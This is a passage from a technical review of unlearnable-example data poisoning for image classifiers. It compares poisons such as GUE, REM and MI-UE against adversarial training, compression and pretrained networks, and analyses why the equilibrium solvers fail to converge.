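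Small differences in test accuracy mean little. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of 13 poisons. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.66 points for GUE and 5.41 points for TAP, an attack that uses adversarial examples as the poison. Most other papers give a single figure without its spread.

### Ordinary training

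Liu and colleagues compared GUE with four earlier poisons, training each network for 100 passes through the data. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

| Poison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.36 | 70.59 |
| Error-minimising noise | 10.16 | 1.90 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 8.35 |
| ShortcutGen | 24.42 | 8.62 |
| TAP | 20.28 | 15.40 |
| DeepConfuse | 22.74 | 25.73 |

Of the methods compared, DeepConfuse is the most similar to GUE. It also trains a noise generator to lower clean accuracy, but it alternates between the two levels of the problem instead of following the gap gradient as GUE does. GUE lowered the network's accuracy by 9.5 points more than DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10 and 17.4 points more on CIFAR-100, so its better solver helped.

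Error-minimising noise, which is generated without regard to clean accuracy, beat GUE on both datasets. In two later tests on CIFAR-10, however, GUE did better. Zhu and colleagues measured 24.17% for error-minimising noise and 12.04% for GUE, and Wang and colleagues measured 18.26% and 11.71%. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues found a much larger lead for error-minimising noise, with 2.09% against 22.79% for GUE.

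Low accuracy under ordinary training is weak evidence that a poisoner has solved the min-max game, because a much simpler method can also produce it. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* computes its noise using only a linear classifier, in less than a minute on one GPU, and a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data reached 12.77% test accuracy.

GUE's noise also works on architectures other than the one it was computed against. Liu and colleagues computed it against a ResNet-18, but four other architectures trained on the poisoned data reached only 12.97% to 14.68% test accuracy. GUE also works on very simple networks, where many poisons fail. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a three-layer fully connected network reached 62.12% after training on clean data, 61.03% with TAP and only 16.97% with GUE.

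With the other poisons that Liu and colleagues plotted, test accuracy peaked early in training and then fell, so a defender with some clean images could use them to find the peak and stop there. With GUE, accuracy stayed low throughout training. The generator also works on images it wasn't trained on. After training on 60% of the CIFAR-10 images, it produced noise for the whole set that held test accuracy to about 20%.

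### GUE-AT against REM

Ordinary GUE loses most of its effect when the defender trains adversarially at 4/255. Liu and colleagues therefore tested GUE-AT, which computes the poison against a defender that trains adversarially. They also tested REM, which minimises the adversarial loss on the poisoned images, and EntF, which mixes the classes' features. In the table, "8-4" means a poison radius of 8/255 and an expected defence radius of 4/255. The columns give the radius the defender actually used.

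| Poison | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.36 | 92.41 | 89.82 |
| EntF | 88.78 | 80.91 | 77.96 |
| GUE | 13.25 | 22.55 | 76.96 |
| GUE-AT (8-2) | 16.11 | 22.27 | 60.11 |
| GUE-AT (8-4) | 17.86 | 21.19 | 52.79 |
| REM (8-2) | 21.14 | 29.75 | 74.20 |
| REM (8-4) | 26.15 | 30.90 | 44.91 |

At 2/255, both versions of GUE-AT reduced test accuracy more than both versions of REM, by 7.5 to 9.7 points when the expected radii match. Ordinary GUE did almost as well, at 22.55%. Modelling the defender's adversarial training lowered accuracy by at most another 1.4 points, although it requires about 30 times as many gradient computations. Solving the adversarial version of the game therefore explains little of GUE's lead over REM at this radius.

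At 4/255, the adversarial version, GUE-AT, cut the defender's accuracy from 76.96% to 52.79%, but REM (8-4) cut it further, to 44.91%. GUE-AT was more effective than REM when the poisoner guessed wrong about the defender. When the poisoner expected 2/255 and the defender used 4/255, accuracy was 60.11% with GUE-AT and 74.20% with REM.

REM's noise stays within 8/255, so the game allows it, and no allowed poison can guarantee more damage than an equilibrium poison. REM's lead at 4/255 therefore suggests that GUE-AT's solver did not reach the equilibrium, perhaps because ten inner steps poorly predict the outcome of adversarial training at a larger radius. The lead does not strictly prove this, because the equilibrium concerns a guaranteed value of the surrogate loss, while the table shows the accuracy of particular trained networks.

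### MI-UE and larger defence radii

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison at defence radii up to 8/255 and added two poisons, SEM and their own MI-UE. SEM is the variant of REM that trains its noise against random perturbations.

MI-UE is based on a finding by Zhu and colleagues that effective poisons reduce the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and for their poisoned versions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Across the poisons they tested, this reduction had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the loss of accuracy. They also derived an upper limit on the error on clean images, which rises as the mutual information falls. A higher limit doesn't guarantee more errors, so the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

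Mutual information is hard to optimise directly, so MI-UE makes the features within each class more alike, which lowers an upper bound on it. For each image, the main part of the loss is

ln( 1 + (sum over other classes of exp(s/τ)) / (sum over the same class of exp(s/τ)) )

where s is the cosine similarity between the image's features and those of another image in the batch, and τ is 0.1. Take just one image from the same class and one from another. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is 0.693. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.0003. A second term penalises distances between features, but it hardly matters. Without it, the defender's accuracy rose from 9.95% to 10.09%, whereas without the similarity term it rose to 51.65%.

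MI-UE is also a bilevel problem, because the features come from a network that minimises cross-entropy on the poisoned images. In practice, the poisoner alternates between training this network and taking ten PGD steps on the noise with the weights fixed. The noise appears directly in the similarity loss, so an ordinary gradient is enough to update it. The loss cannot fall below zero, and it has no term for performance on clean images.

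The table gives the defender's accuracy in these tests. The last column is the highest figure in each row.

| Poison | Ordinary training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | Defender's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 | 94.45 |
| GUE | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 | 84.37 | 86.54 |
| REM | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 | 85.99 |
| SEM | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 | 86.82 |
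| EntF | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 | 91.96 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 | 70.56 |

The GUE row is almost certainly for ordinary GUE, not GUE-AT. Zhu and colleagues do not mention GUE-AT, and their figures of 12.04% under ordinary training and 71.21% at 4/255 are closer to Liu and colleagues' results for GUE (13.25% and 76.96%) than to those for either version of GUE-AT. The table therefore does not show how GUE-AT compares with SEM or MI-UE. GUE-AT is probably weaker than both at 4/255, where Liu and colleagues measured 52.79% for it. That is more than 20 points above the figures for SEM and MI-UE, whereas the two papers' results for REM differ by only about 5 points.

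MI-UE's advantage is clearest at 6/255, where it reduced the defender's test accuracy to 45.55%, while every other poison in the table left it at 76% or higher. At 2/255 it leads GUE by only 0.27 points, and at 4/255 SEM was slightly stronger. MI-UE's source network is trained without adversarial perturbations, so a poison can withstand adversarial training without an adversarially trained source network, even though one seemed essential for REM and SEM.

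With a radius of 8/255, the defender can search far enough to undo any of these poisons, yet MI-UE still reduced accuracy from 85.10% to 70.56%. This does not contradict the radius argument, because its bound helps the defender only if training makes the adversarial loss small.

The last column matters because the defender trains after the data is poisoned, and could use a small set of clean, labelled images to compare several radii and keep the best model. Against EntF, the best choice is ordinary training, which gives 91.96% accuracy. Against GUE, REM and SEM, the defender can reach about 86% with the right radius. Only MI-UE keeps accuracy near 70% at every radius in the table.

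### Compression, purification and augmentation

A defender can also alter the images before training. Zhu and colleagues tested several such defences.

- Cutout hides a random square of each image.
- Image shortcut squeezing (ISS) includes JPEG compression at low quality, which discards fine detail.
- AVA uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise.
- D-VAE does the same with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each image.
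- Orthogonal projection removes the patterns that a linear classifier relies on most.

| Poison | Cutout | JPEG (ISS) | AVA | D-VAE | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.53 | 82.71 | 89.15 | 93.29 | 88.82 |
| Error-minimising noise | 22.90 | 82.78 | 86.62 | 91.42 | 71.70 |
| GUE | 13.98 | 83.10 | 86.63 | 90.58 | 86.96 |
| REM | 26.49 | 82.59 | 86.28 | 86.38 | 29.61 |
| SEM | 14.25 | 81.86 | 87.30 | 88.55 | 23.72 |
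| MI-UE | 10.13 | 81.35 | 86.18 | 84.86 | 19.29 |

JPEG compression and AVA brought accuracy above 80% for all eight poisons that Zhu and colleagues tested, including MI-UE. With JPEG, models trained on poisoned data were about as accurate as models trained on clean data compressed in the same way, so the compression itself causes nearly all the remaining loss of accuracy. Weaker compression is enough against GUE. At a JPEG quality of 30, accuracy was 88.06%, compared with 88.17% for clean images at the same quality. This is higher than every adversarial training result against GUE in the earlier table, and JPEG compression takes far less computation.

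The game defined by Liu and colleagues does not include these defences. Their defender can choose only the network's weights, so an equilibrium poison is not guaranteed to work against someone who compresses the images before training.

Newer poisons target some of these defences. DUNE, the dual-branch poison of Wang and colleagues, combines pixel noise within 8/255 with a colour shift. The shift adds a separate constant to each of the red, green and blue channels, using the same three constants for every image in a class. With DUNE, a ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of only 28.88% after JPEG compression and 26.73% after AVA. Compression largely preserves an image's average colour, and AVA, which removes noise, evidently left much of the shift in place.

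However, DUNE's colour shift does not have to stay within 8/255. Wang and colleagues limit it with three measures of visual similarity, one of which, a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, would by itself allow a typical change of about 25/255. Much of the poison's effect depends on this shift. In their ablation, JPEG compression restored accuracy to 80.65% when the poison contained only the pixel noise. Defences that also correct colours do better against the full poison. Normalising each image's colour channels before compression raised accuracy to 67.97%.

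Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, search automatically for useful image transformations. They first train a network on the poisoned data until it relies on the noise. They then freeze its weights and use gradient ascent to find combinations of up to 18 operations, such as shearing and blurring, that raise its cross-entropy most. Penalties discourage changes that would destroy the image's content. Because the weights are fixed, maximising cross-entropy does not cause runaway growth.

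The learned operations restored accuracy to 80.0% against error-minimising noise, while randomly chosen ones restored it to 77.29%. Against NTGA, a poison computed from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, they reached 85.88% and 80.28% respectively. For the other four poisons, Dang and colleagues reused the operations learned on error-minimising noise, and random choice did better against two of them. They did not test GUE, REM or MI-UE.

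### Pretrained networks

Many people start with a network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, rather than with random weights, and adjust it to their own images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that starting this way undoes much of the protection. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 84.10% with clean data, 61.82% with error-minimising noise, 74.46% with REM and only 23.17% with GUE. With GUE, however, a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% and a pretrained DenseNet-121 reached 72.31%.

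This result also matters for the pessimistic version of the game, in which the least damaged network that fits the poisoned data determines how strong a poison is. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights on data poisoned with GUE reached 12.97% test accuracy. If the pretrained ResNet-50 fits the poisoned images about equally well, it is also a near-best response, and the damage that GUE guarantees is much smaller than the usual test suggests.

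Li and colleagues propose a poison called BAIT for this case. It adds the same noise pattern to every image in a class, chosen so that adding it to an image from any other class makes the network predict the pattern's class. Like GUE, it uses a generator and looks ahead at the defender's training, but by only one step. It minimises cross-entropy towards a wrong label instead of maximising it for the right one, so the objective cannot fall below zero.

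With noise within 8/255, BAIT limited test accuracy to 14.40% for the pretrained ResNet-18 and 14.82% for the ResNet-50. It remained effective under moderate JPEG compression, with accuracy at 27.48% at quality 20 and rising to 68.08% only at quality 10, where clean images gave 73.95%. JPEG compression therefore does not reliably counter every poison within 8/255 unless the defender accepts very heavy compression.

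### Mixtures of clean and poisoned images

All the figures so far are for training sets that were poisoned in full. Poisoning only half of the images is usually not enough to prevent high test accuracy. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on half of the clean CIFAR-10 images and reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise raised accuracy to 92.51%, so the poisoned images slightly helped the model.

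Their own poison lowered it to 69.68%. The method tries to increase the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve:

E_x[ 1 − max over c of p(c | x) ]

Here p(c | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class c. The algorithm estimates this probability from the labels of images with similar features, then changes the images so that those with similar features more often have different labels. The estimated Bayes error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.057 to 0.245.

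Zhang and colleagues prove that small enough steps never lower this estimate, but this does not prove that the data is unlearnable. People can still recognise the altered images, so some classifier must be able to do much better than the estimate implies. The estimate also depends on one network's features and applies to the poisoned images, whereas the test uses clean ones.

Poisoning every image reduced accuracy to 28.12%, a weaker effect than GUE's. Adversarial training raised it to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 21.5% below training on the original data, but they appear to be comparing it with ordinary training. Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data, and Zhu and colleagues measured 85.10% at a radius of 8/255. If the radius was the same, the poison accounts for only about half of the drop.

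Someone protecting one category of pictures cares more about accuracy on that category than about average accuracy. Zhu and colleagues altered only the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. When they used GUE, the trained network correctly classified 0.3% of clean aeroplanes and 95.1% of the other test images. When they altered one class of CIFAR-100, which is 1% of the training data, GUE reduced accuracy on that class only from 88% to 86%, while MI-UE reduced it to 1%.

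## Causes of instability that a bounded loss does not remove

A bounded attack loss does not make the equilibrium solver reliable against every defender. GUE-AT uses the bounded loss L_sur, yet Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm "cannot converge well when the adversarial radius is larger". They do not explain why, but this is consistent with their results, where GUE-AT reduces accuracy less than REM does at a defence radius of 4/255.

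Adversarial training may cycle, the solver may estimate the defender's best response inaccurately, and the defender may have several best responses. Researchers have proved that cycling occurs for simple linear models and have measured how well PGD finds worst cases. Liu and colleagues ran no experiment that separates these causes, so any claim about how much each one matters in GUE-AT is conjecture.

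### Adversarial training that never settles

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied adversarial training of a linear classifier on clean data. In each round, an adversary finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the defender then finds the best weights for the perturbed data. They call a feature non-robust if the magnitude of its average for a class is at most the defence radius, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse that average.

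A two-weight example shows what goes wrong. The label y is +1 or −1, the first feature is always y, and the second is always 0.1y. With a defence radius of 0.2, the adversary can reverse the sign of the second feature but not the first. The defender minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(θ_1x_1 + θ_2x_2)), plus a penalty of θ_1² + θ_2². With these numbers, the best weights are half the values the perturbed features take when y = +1.

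| Round | Perturbed features for y = +1 | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no perturbation) | (1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.05) |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.1) | (0.4, −0.05) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.15) |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.1) | (0.4, −0.05) |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.15) |

The second weight changes sign every round indefinitely. When it is positive, the adversary lowers the second feature until it points to the wrong label, and the defender makes the weight negative. The adversary then raises the feature, and the defender makes the weight positive again.

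The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The adversary moves the second feature to zero, and the defender uses the weights (0.4, 0). The second feature then carries no information about the label, and the adversary gains nothing by moving a feature that has no weight. Balcan and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists whenever the features are independent given the label and have opposite averages in the two classes. The equilibrium classifier is unique and gives every non-robust feature zero weight.

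They also proved that alternating best responses never give a non-robust feature two positive weights in a row or two negative ones. The weights could still converge by shrinking to zero as their signs alternate, so the full non-convergence theorem needs further conditions, including many non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights.

In an experiment with 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that was right 70% of the time, the weights kept fluctuating. The classifier was right on all the clean test data but had no accuracy under attack. The penalty in this experiment was far too weak to meet the theorem's condition, so the problem is not confined to the cases the theorem covers. Balcan and colleagues then put the formula for the worst perturbation directly into the training loss, so that the defender minimised

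max(0, 1 − yθ·x + ε_d · ‖θ‖_1) plus the penalty

where θ·x is the classifier's output and ‖θ‖_1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training became more stable, and the classifier was right 70% of the time with or without an attack.

A test on handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST suggests that ordinary adversarial training avoids most of this cycling. When the defender took one gradient step after each search for the worst perturbation, the classifier was about as robust as with the formula. Taking two steps per search lowered accuracy under attack by 10 points, and taking three lowered it by almost 20. The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation, so a single step goes in the right direction. Further steps optimise against a perturbation that is already out of date. In the two-weight example, single steps of size 0.05 keep the second weight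 between about −0.005 and 0.015.

GUE-AT runs a new PGD search before every training step, so it should avoid the worst of this cycling. But a larger defence radius still makes more features non-robust, which leaves more weights hovering around zero. This could contribute to the poor convergence that Liu and colleagues describe, though the theorem concerns linear classifiers and does not model a poisoner.

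### Conflicts between batches

In *AT-Field*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) look for cycles in the training of deep networks. They treat each training image as a player that changes the network's weights to lower the loss of its own batch. Images in the same batch share one loss, so gradient descent can lower it for all of them. Images in different batches may conflict. For example, an adversarially perturbed image of a cat can have almost the same features as an unperturbed image of a dog. A step that makes the network more confident about the cat then makes it less confident about the dog, and a later batch containing the dog reverses the step.

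Xu and colleagues' argument that such conflicts prevent convergence is weaker than the proof they claim, because it assumes that within a small region two batch losses either always rise and fall together or always move in opposite directions. With more than one weight, the two gradients can meet at any angle, and some steps then lower both losses.

Even when two batches push a parameter in opposite directions, the resulting cycle can be small. Suppose one batch has the loss (θ − 1)² and the other (θ + 1)², and training alternates between them. With a step size of 0.1, θ settles into a cycle between −0.11 and 0.11. A step size of 0.01 shrinks the range to between −0.01 and 0.01. In both cases, the average of θ over the cycle is at the minimum of the combined loss.

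The experiments give the idea some support. For each perturbed image, the method finds the clean training image with the most similar features and adds that image's loss to the same update. Adding this step to TDAT, an existing training method, raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.25% to 83.07% and accuracy against 50-step PGD from 55.90% to 56.73%. Matching images at random removed the benefit. However, the gains are less than one percentage point, and they are gains in accuracy, not direct evidence of reduced cycling. The search can also pair images with the same label, although the theory predicts a conflict only when the labels differ.

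### Errors in the inner searches

The solver's gap compares the training loss of the current classifier with that of a copy trained for ten more steps. In GUE-AT, both losses depend on PGD, which can miss the worst perturbation and so underestimate the loss. Suppose the true losses are 1.50 for the classifier and 1.40 for its copy, but the PGD estimates are 1.48 and 1.32. The measured gap is then 0.16 instead of 0.10. If PGD underestimates the classifier's loss by more than the copy's, the measured gap is too small.

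In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the TDAT network classified 56.85% of test images correctly under ten-step PGD, but only 48.33% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. For at least 8.5% of the test images, therefore, a successful perturbation existed that ten-step PGD did not find.

This probably overstates the relevant error, because the solver is meant to maximise the loss, not the number of mistakes. Running PGD for 50 steps lowered accuracy by only about one point more, whereas an attack based on the margin between logits lowered it by 6.7 points. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the choice of loss rather than from stopping after ten steps. The comparison is indirect, because GUE-AT's PGD search maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence in TRADES.

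Stopping the defender's training after ten steps is likely to be a bigger problem. Ye and colleagues assume that the squared length of the training gradient is at least κ times the gap. Under their assumptions, each descent step of size α leaves at most a fraction 1 − ακ/2 of the gap, so after T steps at most

(1 − ακ/2)^T

of it remains. If ακ is 0.2, ten steps leave at most 35% of the gap. If ακ is 0.02, they may leave as much as 90%, and the solver may see only a tenth of the true gap. It would then take about 105 steps to guarantee what ten steps guarantee in the easier problem. Running the solver for more iterations does not help, because the error term in Ye and colleagues' convergence theorem depends on T and not on the number of outer iterations.

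Larger defence radii probably make both α and κ smaller. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) finds that training with a larger radius reaches sharper minima, which require smaller steps. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) describes how a large radius also makes gradients small early in training, when the network is still far from a good solution. A small gradient and a large gap mean a small κ. Together, these findings offer the most direct explanation of why GUE-AT gets worse as the radius grows, although neither paper studies poisoning.

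The worst perturbation can also change abruptly when the weights change slightly, which makes the training loss less smooth. In the two-weight example, the gradient with respect to the second weight jumps from −0.3 to 0.1 as that weight passes zero. Ye and colleagues' theorem assumes there are no such jumps, so it would not cover adversarial training even if every loss were bounded. Networks with ReLU activations technically break this assumption even without adversarial training.

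According to *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, starting with a small radius and increasing it during training reduces sensitivity to the learning rate and improves robustness. A poisoner could do the same in GUE-AT, or increase the number of inner steps as the radius grows, but Liu and colleagues do not report trying either.

### Several best responses

More inner steps would not help if the defender's training loss has several minima. Take a single weight θ and a poison described by one number w, with the training loss

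h(w, θ) = (θ² − 1)² − wθ

At w = 0.1, this loss has a minimum of about 0.10 near θ = −0.99 and a lower one of about −0.10 near θ = 1.01. A classifier at θ = −0.99 has a true gap of 0.20, but descent that starts there stays there, so the solver estimates a gap of zero regardless of how many steps it takes.

If the poisoner raises w gradually, the left-hand minimum disappears at about w = 1.54. Training from the left ends at θ = −0.61 when w = 1.53 but at θ = 1.16 when w = 1.55, so a change of 0.02 in w moves the trained weight by 1.77. If the two solutions perform very differently on clean images, the poisoner's payoff also jumps, and the gradient just before the jump can't be used to predict it. A bounded attack loss limits the size of the jump but does not remove it.

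Liu and colleagues see it as an advantage that the dynamic barrier method does not need a unique best response. The method can run without one, but Ye and colleagues' result for several minima relies on what they call attraction points. An attraction point is where gradient descent ends up from a given start, so it can change abruptly when the poison changes, as in this example.

Some of this non-uniqueness is harmless. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its predictions, so the poisoner's payoff stays the same. The defender's starting point can matter a great deal, however, since GUE did far less damage to a pretrained ResNet-50 than to one trained from random weights. Nobody appears to have measured whether the defender's solution switches while GUE-AT is running, and this result does not show that it does.

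The slack in the existence theorem guarantees an equilibrium despite such jumps, but gives no method for finding it. *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (2026) considers problems in which the follower may have more than one solution but the follower's permitted choices do not depend on the leader. The poisoning game belongs to this class because the poison does not change which weights the defender may use. The paper cites recent work showing that these problems are geometrically and computationally hard, although they are sometimes called simple. Hardness for the class does not prove that any particular poisoning game is hard.

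### A poisoning game with a convergence proof

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) studies a game in which convergence is much easier to control. The attacker only flips the labels of training examples. The order of moves is also reversed, so the model leads and the attacker follows.

The model is a kernel support vector machine, which classifies a new point by its similarity to the training points. Each training point i has a weight a_i between 0 and a fixed limit C, and points with large weights influence the decision most. In each round, the attacker flips the labels of the k points with the largest weights. The model then takes one gradient step on the relabelled data and projects its weights back onto the permitted set.

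The projection keeps every weight at or below C, but this alone does not make the weights converge. In the two-weight example, the second weight stays between −0.05 and 0.15 without ever settling.

The main theorem is a local result, which guarantees that weights starting close enough to an equilibrium stay close and converge to it if the steps are small enough. The proof assumes that there are no ties at the equilibrium, so the attacker has exactly one best response. Near the equilibrium, the same k points have the largest weights, so the attacker flips the same labels every time. Training then amounts to solving a fixed convex problem, which projected gradient descent handles well.

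One step in the published proof does not hold in general. The proof measures distance by the largest difference in any single weight and requires each update to shrink this distance by a factor κ_λ below 1. For three training points with pairwise similarity 0.9, a learning rate of η gives κ_λ = 1 + 0.8η, which is above 1 however small η is. The conclusion still holds for the usual kernel and distinct training points with Euclidean distance instead. The theorem also assumes an attacker who always flips the top k labels, but the algorithm in the experiments picks k labels at random from a larger group.

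Bal and colleagues add a global result, convergence from any starting point, under the condition

2(κ_y + κ_y′) · k / (1 − κ_λ) < δ

Here κ_y and κ_y′ measure how strongly flipped labels affect the weights, and δ is half the difference between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest weights at the equilibrium. The paper's experiments do not satisfy this condition. With 500 training points, at least five flips and a learning rate of at most 0.0007, the left side is at least 28 times C, while δ cannot exceed half of C. The defence still helped when an attacker had already flipped 25% of the labels in this data set, reaching a final accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary support vector machine.
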